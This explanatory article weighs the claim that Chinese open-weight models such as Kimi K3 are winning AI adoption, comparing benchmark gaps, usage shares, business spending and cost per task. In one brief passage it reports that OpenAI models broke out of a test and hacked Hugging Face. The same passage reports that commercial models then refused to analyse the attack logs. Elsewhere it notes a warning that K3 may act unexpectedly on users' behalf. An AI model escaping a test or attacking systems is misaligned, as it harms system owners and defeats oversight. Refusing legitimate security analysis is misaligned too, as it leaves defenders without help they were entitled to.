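# The argument that China is winning AI adoption after Kimi K3

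## The argument and where it came from

In August 2026 the broker XTB published an article in Indonesian titled "AI Race 2026: China Mulai Menang di Adopsi", or "AI Race 2026: China Is Starting to Win on Adoption". XTB argued that Chinese AI models still trail American ones at the top of the ability rankings but have begun to dominate among developers choosing a model and companies weighing costs, which it said may matter far more. Commentators in the United States, South Africa and China made similar arguments around the same time. Many started from Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026 and soon released for anyone to download.

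### Terms and background

The argument concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes such a model as an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the system can produce humanlike text. Companies measure and bill the use of a model in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Sellers usually quote a price per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a customer sends (input). Most business use runs through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and lets the seller meter them.

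Makers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights on private servers. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models privately or modify them. XTB and many others call these models open-source, but James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that people confuse the two terms. An open-source release should also include enough information and code for outsiders to study the system, whereas an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history hidden.

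Moonshot AI released K3 on July 16, 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and 104 billion of them are active at a time, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot said that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but beat the other models in the comparison. Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

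The weights followed on July 27. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. Few users can therefore host it themselves, and most will rent access from a company that can. Willison counted seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models, and most of the seven charged the same as Moonshot. The licence requires larger sellers of model access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially.

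The Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to draw on Anthropic's Fable in building K3, Fortune (2026) reported. Beijing rejects the broader charge that Chinese startups illicitly extract technology from American models.

### The argument in steps

XTB's reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The best Chinese models are now nearly as capable as the best American ones.
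2. They cost far less to use.
3. Their weights are open, so anyone can run and adapt them.
4. Usage data show developers and companies already switching to them.
5. How widely people use a technology matters more than where it ranks on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability.
6. Therefore China is winning the part of the race that matters.

The broker took almost all of its evidence from other sources. Its three charts come from Bloomberg, which drew on Artificial Analysis (a firm that tests models), OpenRouter, and Sensor Tower (a firm that tracks app downloads). The size of the capability gap comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and the figures on American companies come from CNBC.

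XTB writes that the American lead in capability shrank from between 17 and 31 points in 2023 to 2.7 points in March 2026, but the 2.7 is a percentage in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). It is based on scores from Arena, a ranking of models' relative performance, where Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is also four months older than K3. Analysts who measure the gap in time find a more noticeable one. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution puts Chinese models six to nine months behind, and a US government testing centre puts them about eight months behind.

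XTB also supports the first premise by comparing investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, so China came close with far less money. The broker acknowledges that the Chinese total omits most state support, which may be much larger.

XTB compares the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, about $0.87 per million output tokens, with that of Claude Opus 4.8, about $25. In its example, 50 million tokens a month cost roughly $5,000 with Opus 4.8 and $28 with DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash. But at the price XTB quotes, the Opus 4.8 bill would be $1,250 even if every token were output. That is still about 45 times the V4 Flash bill, so the error exaggerates the premise about price but doesn't undermine it.

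XTB cites two figures as evidence of switching, and both come from one marketplace, OpenRouter. The first is the Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens, which rose from 5–10 percent in early 2025 to about 60 percent by mid-2026. The second is CNBC's report that Chinese models had taken more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens every week since February, which also uses OpenRouter data (Quartz, 2026). XTB concedes that OpenRouter captures only part of the world's AI use, but earlier in the article it says without this caveat that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in global token volume.

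XTB offers no data for the fifth premise, which is the step from "popular" to "winning". It relies on a general rule about technology markets, that the best product does not always win and that distribution, cost and ecosystem often decide the outcome. XTB argues that investors should ask whose technology people use most before asking whose is smartest. Investors would also want to know who earns money from that use, but XTB says only that Chinese makers put adoption ahead of profit margins.

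XTB's conclusion is more modest than its headline. The broker looks at Sensor Tower's figures for consumer apps, where ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are far ahead of DeepSeek and Kimi. It then writes that China is growing stronger in the "backend" (the models that developers build into their software), while the United States still dominates the "frontend" (the apps that people open on their phones). The article's final claim about China's strength is therefore limited to developers and token volume.

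XTB's analysts have also published differing views. In June its Polish analyst Kamil Szczepański wrote in XTB's *Komentarz Giełdowy* that nothing suggested the Chinese competition would last. He thought that Chinese policy aimed at adoption inside China, that Western firms' switch to Chinese models was a side effect, and that those models could hardly earn money on the scale of the American ones. A month later, in *IA de China vs. EE.UU* (2026), XTB's Latin American desk expected different countries to lead in advanced models, physical infrastructure, software and distribution.

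### Stronger and weaker versions

The argument predates K3. In *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (Foreign Policy, May 7, 2026), the columnist Agathe Demarais argued that Western policymakers and executives were fixated on the wrong race, watching chips and the most advanced models while China built an ecosystem of open models that were cheap and good enough for most purposes. She goes further than XTB in predicting that Chinese models may become global standards, and that even better technology may then struggle to displace them. The article opens by calling Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, the most widely used AI in the world over the previous two weeks, based on its first place on the OpenRouter leaderboard. A ranking on one marketplace for developers doesn't support that claim, because most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never use OpenRouter.

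Demarais also discusses the American export controls on advanced AI chips, which XTB's August article leaves out. She accepts that the controls slow Chinese firms down, but argues that firms competing on access and low cost do not need the latest chips to win. Analysts in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, went further, saying that US restrictions had sped up innovation in China and that open release would spread AI to smaller companies and developing countries. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, gives a more sober account. It agrees that Chinese firms responded to the constraints with their own innovations, but stresses that computing power in China remains scarce. Moonshot's halt on new subscriptions complicates Demarais's argument, because a company can design a low-cost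 model without the newest chips and still lack the hardware to serve everyone who wants it. That is one reason to let others host the weights.

K3 prompted the boldest version of the argument, by Simon Brown in the South African magazine Financial Mail. Just before the weights came out, he wrote that China "has won the AI race" by making OpenAI and Anthropic worth much less. He estimated that Chinese products give buyers 90 percent of the ability at 5 percent of the cost, and argued that this is good enough to leave the two companies largely worthless except for the most demanding work. He compared the outcome with solar panels, batteries and electric cars, where Chinese manufacturers combined cheap capital with fierce competition at home.

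Brown gets the 5 percent by comparing about $10 per million tokens for the best American models with $0.50 for K3. Moonshot lists K3 at $3 for input and $15 for output, and charges less than a dollar only for input its servers have already stored. Fortune (2026) calls K3 relatively pricey by Chinese standards and gives Fable's output price as $50, so K3's output costs 30 percent as much as Fable's. Cheaper Chinese models exist, but they did not come as close to Fable in ability as K3 did, so Brown has credited K3 with roughly the price of a less capable model.

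Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, published the week K3 launched, argues that building the smartest models may no longer be enough to win. It reasons that most corporate tasks are routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, which a business can send to a cheap model while saving the expensive one for hard problems. An unnamed investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. The investor has money in the industry, and the forecast covers open models in general, including American ones. Axios points to Nvidia and to Thinking Machines, a startup that released its first open-weight model the same week. If open models take the routine work, China benefits only as long as the best open models are Chinese.

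Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the site where most makers of open-weight models post them. On August 3 he told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models right now". He added that he would not be surprised to see them dominate among the most capable models of all, open or closed, by the end of 2026 or during 2027 (Quartz, 2026). He credits their habit of building on one another's published work, while the big American labs build "in silos".

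The first half of Delangue's statement covers only open models, so it is narrower than XTB's thesis. The second half is bolder because it drops the concession that China is winning without leading. Several outlets compressed the two into a claim that China is winning the AI race. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* did too, but noted that the framing suits a company whose whole business is hosting open models. Delangue can cite an example from his own firm. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, commercial American models refused to process the attack logs, and his staff analysed them with a Chinese open-weight model running on their own machines.

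The most cautious version of the argument draws on company spending data. Nolan (2026), a reporter, writes in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy, and that the data suggest "at least a minor shift" towards open models. Nolan and Brown wrote about Chinese models within about a month of each other, and they differ partly because they counted different things.

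### Five ways to count adoption

Most statements of the thesis measure adoption in tokens. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models 18.97 trillion, according to the Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Token counts give more weight to a program that processes text all night than to a lawyer who asks one hard question. OpenRouter's count also leaves out most direct sales. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), an analysis of a year of OpenRouter data by the French outlet Journal du Net, warns that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the big cloud providers. That is probably why OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter.

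American AI companies lead by number of paying business customers. Ramp, a financial-software firm that tracks its business customers' spending, put Anthropic's market share at 43.5 percent in July 2026 and OpenAI's at 39.7 percent, Nolan reports. Of the businesses that spent on AI, 6.1 percent paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5 percent in January. These platforms sell access to many makers' models, and firms usually reach Chinese models through them. Because the platforms also carry American models, the 6.1 percent does not measure how many businesses pay for Chinese ones.

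A model can produce most of the tokens a company buys but account for little of its spending. If a company has DeepSeek V4 Pro write 10 million tokens at $0.87 per million and Claude Fable 5 write 1 million at $50, the Chinese model accounts for 91 percent of the output tokens and 15 percent of the bill. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that the growth of Chinese models since March nearly tripled OpenRouter's token volume while the platform's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. DeepSeek, the most-used maker on OpenRouter over the year to August, took in only about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026 and made a loss.

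Downloads and derived models again favour China. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country, according to figures The Next Web attributes to Delangue. A download may lead to heavy use or to none, and The Next Web calls the metric soft. Derived models are firmer evidence, because making one takes effort. Thomson Reuters built an in-house model for document review on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and the legal-software firm Harvey built one on K3. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines may not buy tokens from anyone, so this kind of adoption can be missing from OpenRouter's and Ramp's totals.

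The last measure of adoption is the number of people who use each country's AI. American assistants lead by a wide margin in monthly app downloads, according to Sensor Tower figures reproduced by XTB. Those figures exclude China, the home market of DeepSeek and Kimi, so they don't measure how many people use Chinese AI in total.

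## "Good enough" models and the limits of benchmark rank

XTB's argument requires Chinese models to be good enough, even if the best of them doesn't equal the best American model. Demarais and Brown also consider them good enough. A model is good enough for a task when its work reaches the quality the task needs, so the buyer wouldn't pay more for a more capable one. The same model can therefore be good enough for sorting customer emails but nowhere near good enough for checking a company's accounts.

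### Why a lower-ranked model can sell more

Benchmarks usually rank models by their average score over many tests, but a buyer wants to know which models can do particular tasks. Suppose six models can all copy the date and the total from an invoice without mistakes. A company with a million invoices gains nothing by picking the top-ranked model, so it will choose on price, speed and convenience, and it may well pick the sixth-ranked one. If most of the work companies pay for is like this, the sixth model can outsell the first across the whole market.

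Some companies do buy this way. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and capable enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its Qwen-based model, and the company's technology chief said that useful results don't require ever larger and more expensive models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in automating repetitive tasks.

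An average score can also miss qualities that users care about. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores near the top of the main rankings. But the AI blogger thezvi found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most users' feedback was negative because, although the model solves very hard problems, it often misjudges what the user wanted.

### When the best model is worth its price

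The case for a cheaper model weakens as mistakes become more expensive. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per task and is right 95 percent of the time, while a better model costs a dollar and is right 99 percent of the time. If a person can repair each mistake for $5, a task costs 35 cents on average with the cheap model and $1.05 with the better one. If each mistake costs $100, the averages become $5.10 and $2. The better model is cheaper overall whenever a mistake costs more than $22.50, which is the difference in price divided by the difference in error rate.

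Long tasks have a similar effect, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't recover from an error, will finish a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish about 90 percent. Two models that look almost equal on short questions can therefore perform very differently as agents, which carry out many steps without supervision. Even the best agents failed about one attempt in three on structured tests, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

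Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and that its output can become very unstable if a user switches to it mid-session. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, noted methodological errors in K3's audits of statistical work, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

K3 isn't weak at every long task, though. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a benchmark of extended software work, compared with 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Claude Fable 5. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5, compared with 53.3 for Fable. A buyer would have to test K3 on the work they need done to learn whether it is good enough.

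### How far behind the Chinese models are

The 2.7 percent gap that XTB took from Stanford is based on votes on Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. That percentage means little in itself, because the rating scale has no natural zero. On the usual formula for such ratings, the American model's 39-point lead means that voters would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It concludes, more mildly than XTB, that cost, speed and reliability "may play a greater role" in adoption as the leading models become harder to tell apart.

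When K3 arrived in July, its rank depended heavily on the test:

- **First** for building web interfaces. Notebookcheck gives K3's score on Arena's board for this work as 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. Developers made the comparisons blind, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).
- **Second** overall at the testing firm Vals AI, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol, as reported by Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*.
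- **Third** on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which found K3 comparable to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.
- **Ninth** on a general board for text and writing, up from 38th for its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

The first-place ranking drew the most attention, but it covers only one kind of programming. Moonshot itself reported a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the two leading closed models.

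A survey by NIKKEI Digital Governance, part of the Japanese newspaper group, and Weights & Biases, an American company that makes tools for AI developers, ranked K3 sixth overall. 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese report on the results, says K3 scored above the models from Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. K3 came eighth for reliability and ninth for software development, but 33rd for ethics (declining to give immoral answers or help with crime) and 70th for judging whether a document's content is inappropriate. The last two results may not matter to a company that wants a programming assistant, but the 70th place alone could lead a company to rule K3 out for moderating a children's forum.

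Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model made by training K3 further. At its launch in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). About a month later, it scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. American labs had released better models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed which tests the index includes, so the two standings aren't comparable.

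Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoids that problem by using a separate index from the same firm that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and counts the days since. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the meantime. On that date, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among open models.

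Three months is at the low end of the estimates. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When K3 launched, thezvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3* and argued that the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from before K3, offers some support for this. It compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka's figure also leaves out any stronger models that the labs had not released.

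If a task's demands stay the same, even a long lag eventually stops mattering. On a set of tests from that period, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5, according to SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*. A company whose work needed GPT-4o's level of ability has had a Chinese alternative ever since. The lag matters for work that models have only just become able to do. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated in September that closed models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. Open models reach the same point about 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. During those months, a company that wants a model to do a full day's work has to buy a closed one or wait.

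### What businesses bought

If buyers stop paying for improvements once a model is good enough, many of them should pass over the most capable model. The spending data in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* suggest that they did. Businesses were willing to use a top model, but most wouldn't pay double for one. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the dollars they spent there, which implies that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly half Fable's price, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of its dollars, so businesses paid no premium for it over OpenAI's other models.

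Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable had reached the upper limit of what businesses will spend, and that "more performance is not worth the price tag". One month of data is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Large companies take time to test and approve a new model, and the US government had briefly blocked Fable's release. But the sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp thinks use among businesses in general was probably even lower.

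Fable still brought in about three-quarters as much money as Sol in July, so some buyers thought the extra ability was worth paying for. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, says companies decide whether to pay for a closed model one workload at a time, which could explain both facts.

A month later, Kharazian reported in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) that frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45 percent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Some businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to limit the use of frontier models, because standard models performed well and cost less. However, the frontier share was still higher than at the start of July, and part of the August peak may have come from companies trying out new models before settling on cheaper ones.

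The same data count against the next step in XTB's argument. The growth in volume came from GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude's Sonnet series, the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both cutting prices at the time. Ramp found no sign that open-source or Chinese models were driving the change. In August, Nolan had suggested that customers who wouldn't pay for the newest American models might be turning to open ones. Ramp's later figures suggest that they were mostly choosing cheaper American models instead.

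Self-hosted models may still be missing from Ramp's data. Kharazian also wrote in the first of the two letters that the most advanced spenders were putting more money into open models, while first-time buyers still chose American labs. Chinese models may therefore be gaining among the heaviest users before the change shows in the totals.

A company that trades down has good reasons to stay with its supplier. Moving from Opus to Sonnet usually means changing a setting under an existing contract and security review, while moving to a Chinese model can require new ones. Some companies can't use Chinese models at all. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations ruled out Qwen and other Chinese models for compliance or branding reasons. K3 is also an awkward choice for routine work. In thezvi's judgement, it costs too much to replace the small, cheap open models and will usually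 lose to the best closed ones.

Demand for "good enough" models is real, but it does not by itself favour Chinese ones. Comparisons of K3 with Fable, like Brown's, use the American model that cost-conscious buyers had already passed over. To win those buyers, a Chinese model has to be a better deal than Terra or Sonnet on work all three can do, and the difference has to justify the trouble of switching.

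## Price per token and cost per task

Most claims that Chinese models are the better deal start from list prices. XTB puts the price of a million output tokens at about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes Opus about 29 times as expensive as DeepSeek's best model, and Sol about 34 times. The prices were real, but they don't show what it costs to get the finished work companies want.

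### XTB's example, recomputed

XTB's example of 50 million tokens a month overstates both bills. If every token were output, Opus 4.8 would cost $1,250 rather than $5,000, and V4 Flash would cost $14 rather than $28 at the $0.28 per million tokens then listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The correct ratio is about 89 to 1, not the 179 to 1 that XTB's figures imply. The example also compares a flagship model, Opus 4.8, with a small one, V4 Flash. V4 Pro would cost $43.50, which lowers the ratio to about 29 to 1.

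Buyers also pay for input tokens, though. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach logged a session in which K3 built a web page. It took in 13.64 million tokens and wrote 82,307, which is 0.6 percent of the total. Input far exceeds output because coding agents resend the instructions and earlier work with every request. The seller can cache this repeated text and charge less for it, and about 12.9 million of Dubach's input tokens came from the cache.

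Kimi charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. Dubach's session would cost about $7.30 at those rates, with output making up only a sixth of the total. The same tokens would cost about $12.20 at Claude Opus 5's prices, which match Opus 4.8's, and 44 cents at V4 Pro's old prices. The Opus cost is about 28 times the V4 Pro cost, so XTB's comparison of token prices holds for a realistic mix of tokens.

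### Paying for finished work

To work out the cost of a finished task, a buyer also has to count failed attempts and the time someone spends checking:

cost per accepted task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ success rate + checking

Dividing by the success rate includes the cost of failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each result the buyer accepts. "Checking" is the cost of reviewing each attempt until one passes.

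Suppose, ignoring the cost of input tokens, that one model charges Opus 4.8's price, writes 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time. A second model charges V4 Pro's old price, writes 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The tokens for each accepted result cost 56 cents with the first model and 7 cents with the second, so a 29-fold difference in price per token becomes an eightfold difference in cost per result. If a person also spends $1 of working time checking each attempt, the totals are $1.67 and $1.40. Once a check costs more than about $2.20, the first model is cheaper to use. The second keeps most of its advantage only where checking is almost free, for instance where software can test the result automatically.

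List prices can mislead in comparisons between American models too. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, but it used about 40 percent fewer tokens on the tests in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), so running them cost only about 20 percent more.

### Measured costs

The most widely quoted measurement comes from an article CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa published in May. Running ten standard evaluations cost $4,811 with Claude, $1,071 with DeepSeek, and $544 with Zhipu's GLM, according to Shopifreaks' *CNBC's Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026). Digital Today also reports $3,357 for ChatGPT and $948 for a version of Kimi that preceded K3.

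CNBC took the figures from Artificial Analysis, whose April report gives about $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting, which makes the model reason longest. In the same report, GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude's score for about $1,200, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it for about $900. An American company could therefore have matched Claude's score with an American model for less than the cost of running Kimi. CNBC's contrast between $4,811 and $948 depends heavily on using Claude at its most expensive setting.

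In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, this time including K3. The output prices below were in force at the time.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 57 | $0.94 |
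| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 56 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 51 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | 51 | $0.21 |

K3's price per output token was half of Sol's, but its average task cost only 10 percent less because it used more tokens. The newsletter Ben's Bites also judged K3 inefficient with tokens in *Better design than Fable*. Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model, cost more per output token than the Chinese GLM-5.2 but a third less per task, and reached the same score. OpenAI has since cut Luna's price.

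K3 was also unusually expensive for a Chinese model. Its output price was 17 times V4 Pro's, and Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) reports an increase of more than 3.5 times over the previous Kimi. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Chinese labs have deliberately chosen different pricing strategies, with at least one betting that a frontier model should command a frontier price. XTB's first two premises, near-equal ability and far lower cost, therefore fit different Chinese models.

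K3 had a larger cost advantage in a later trial, in which Bloomberg and the testing firm Vals AI asked seven models to build an online coffee shop from the same prompts. Most of the sites worked fully, apart from some design flaws. *Competition For Capital* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes the results and picks out Fable 5 and K3 as the best two, at $48.99 and $11.99 respectively. The trial was part of a Bloomberg analysis that *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (Semafor, 2026) covered on August 20. That analysis is probably the source of XTB's charts.

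Fable cost 4.1 times as much as K3 in Bloomberg's trial and 2.9 times as much on the Artificial Analysis index. The index is the better guide to general use because it averages many tasks, while Bloomberg tested only one, of a kind at which K3 is especially strong. Bloomberg also used the top models from Anthropic and the Chinese firms but cheaper ones from OpenAI and Google, so its trial doesn't show whether K3 would have cost less than Sol.

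Companies have measured savings on their own work too. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Uber paid $0.30 per code review with the most expensive open model it tested and between $0.50 and $2.50 with the closed frontier models. Pinterest's chief executive told investors that open models the company had trained further on its own data cost less than 8 percent as much per transaction as comparable closed ones.

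Gergely also writes that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56 percent, but in the interview he quotes, only the costs of some advanced tasks fell by "as much as" 56 percent, while quality fell 2 percent. AT&T's developers still use the newest closed models for complex coding. All three companies were describing open models in general, so the savings aren't evidence for Chinese models alone.

### Why Chinese models can be cheap

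Much of the saving comes from the design of the models. K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models are sparse, which means they divide their parameters into many groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. K3 uses just under 4 percent of its parameters for each token. V4 Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so K3 needs far less than its total size suggests. The inactive parameters still take up memory, which is why a host needs so many chips to run K3 at all.

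In standard attention, a model relates each new token to the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. K3 replaces part of this with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. SemiAnalysis also lists four-bit weights among K3's techniques. These take up about a quarter of the memory of the common 16-bit format, so the chips move less data for each token.

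Caching saves even more on agentic work. Moonshot charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached text, and before August DeepSeek charged 1/120 of its normal input price for cached text on V4 Pro. Huxiu reports that more than 90 percent of K3's input comes from the cache, and the same was true in Dubach's session.

Because the weights are open, other companies can also undercut the maker. Doubleword sells V4 Flash output at $0.18 per million tokens, or $0.09 for jobs that can wait a day, while DeepSeek charged $0.28 even before it raised its price. More than 40 hosts offer the newer V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, where heavy caching and competition bring the input price down to about $0.0094 per million tokens, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Competition lowered K3's price less because few hosts have the hardware to run it.

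It is harder to establish how much margin the makers give up. An unnamed insider in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said in June that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone, which would leave nothing to pay for the chips. Huxiu, by contrast, puts the gross margins of leading Chinese models at 20 to 40 percent. V4 Pro's price history suggests that business strategy affected its price as well as engineering. The model launched in April at a full price of $3.48 for output, with a temporary 75 percent discount that DeepSeek made permanent in May, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026). The $0.87 that XTB quotes is the discounted price.

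### American cuts and a Chinese increase

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20 percent, to $2 and $12. XTB wrote in August that OpenAI was reportedly considering a large price cut, but OpenAI had already announced these cuts.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cut to greater efficiency. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 percent, and that its experiments made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Together those gains would lower costs by roughly 30 percent. OpenAI mentions other improvements, but competition probably accounts for part of the cut. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) notes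 that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Other American prices followed:

- **Anthropic** cancelled a 50 percent increase planned for Claude Sonnet 5 on September 1 and kept its launch price of $2 for input and $10 for output.
- **Google** priced Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the rate of the previous version, until January 1, 2027.
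- **OpenAI** cut GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 on August 21. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a promotion running until at least November 21.
- **Anthropic** later priced Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Sonnet 5 and Terra, which many American businesses had already been choosing to save money, now both cost less per token than K3.

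DeepSeek instead raised its prices on August 16, with rates that double at peak times. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* attributes the increase to demand for computing outpacing supply. The price of V4 Pro's output rose from $0.87 to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. The increase of "as much as 1,100%" in the headline of Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) applies to the peak price of cached input, which had cost almost nothing. A session like Dubach's would cost about twice as much off-peak and four times as much at peak.

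American customers mostly avoid DeepSeek's peak rate, which applies on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, when it is evening or night in the United States. European customers pay it for part of the morning.

For a few weeks, DeepSeek's price increase may have made an American model, OpenAI's Luna, the cheaper choice for simple work. Willison reproduced a chart from Artificial Analysis that put an update of V4 Flash at about $0.028 per index task, with a score of 50. DeepSeek's new prices would have raised that to between $0.044 and $0.07 off-peak, and more at peak. Luna's July figure of $0.21, reduced by 80 percent, comes to about $0.042. These figures support the September claim by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

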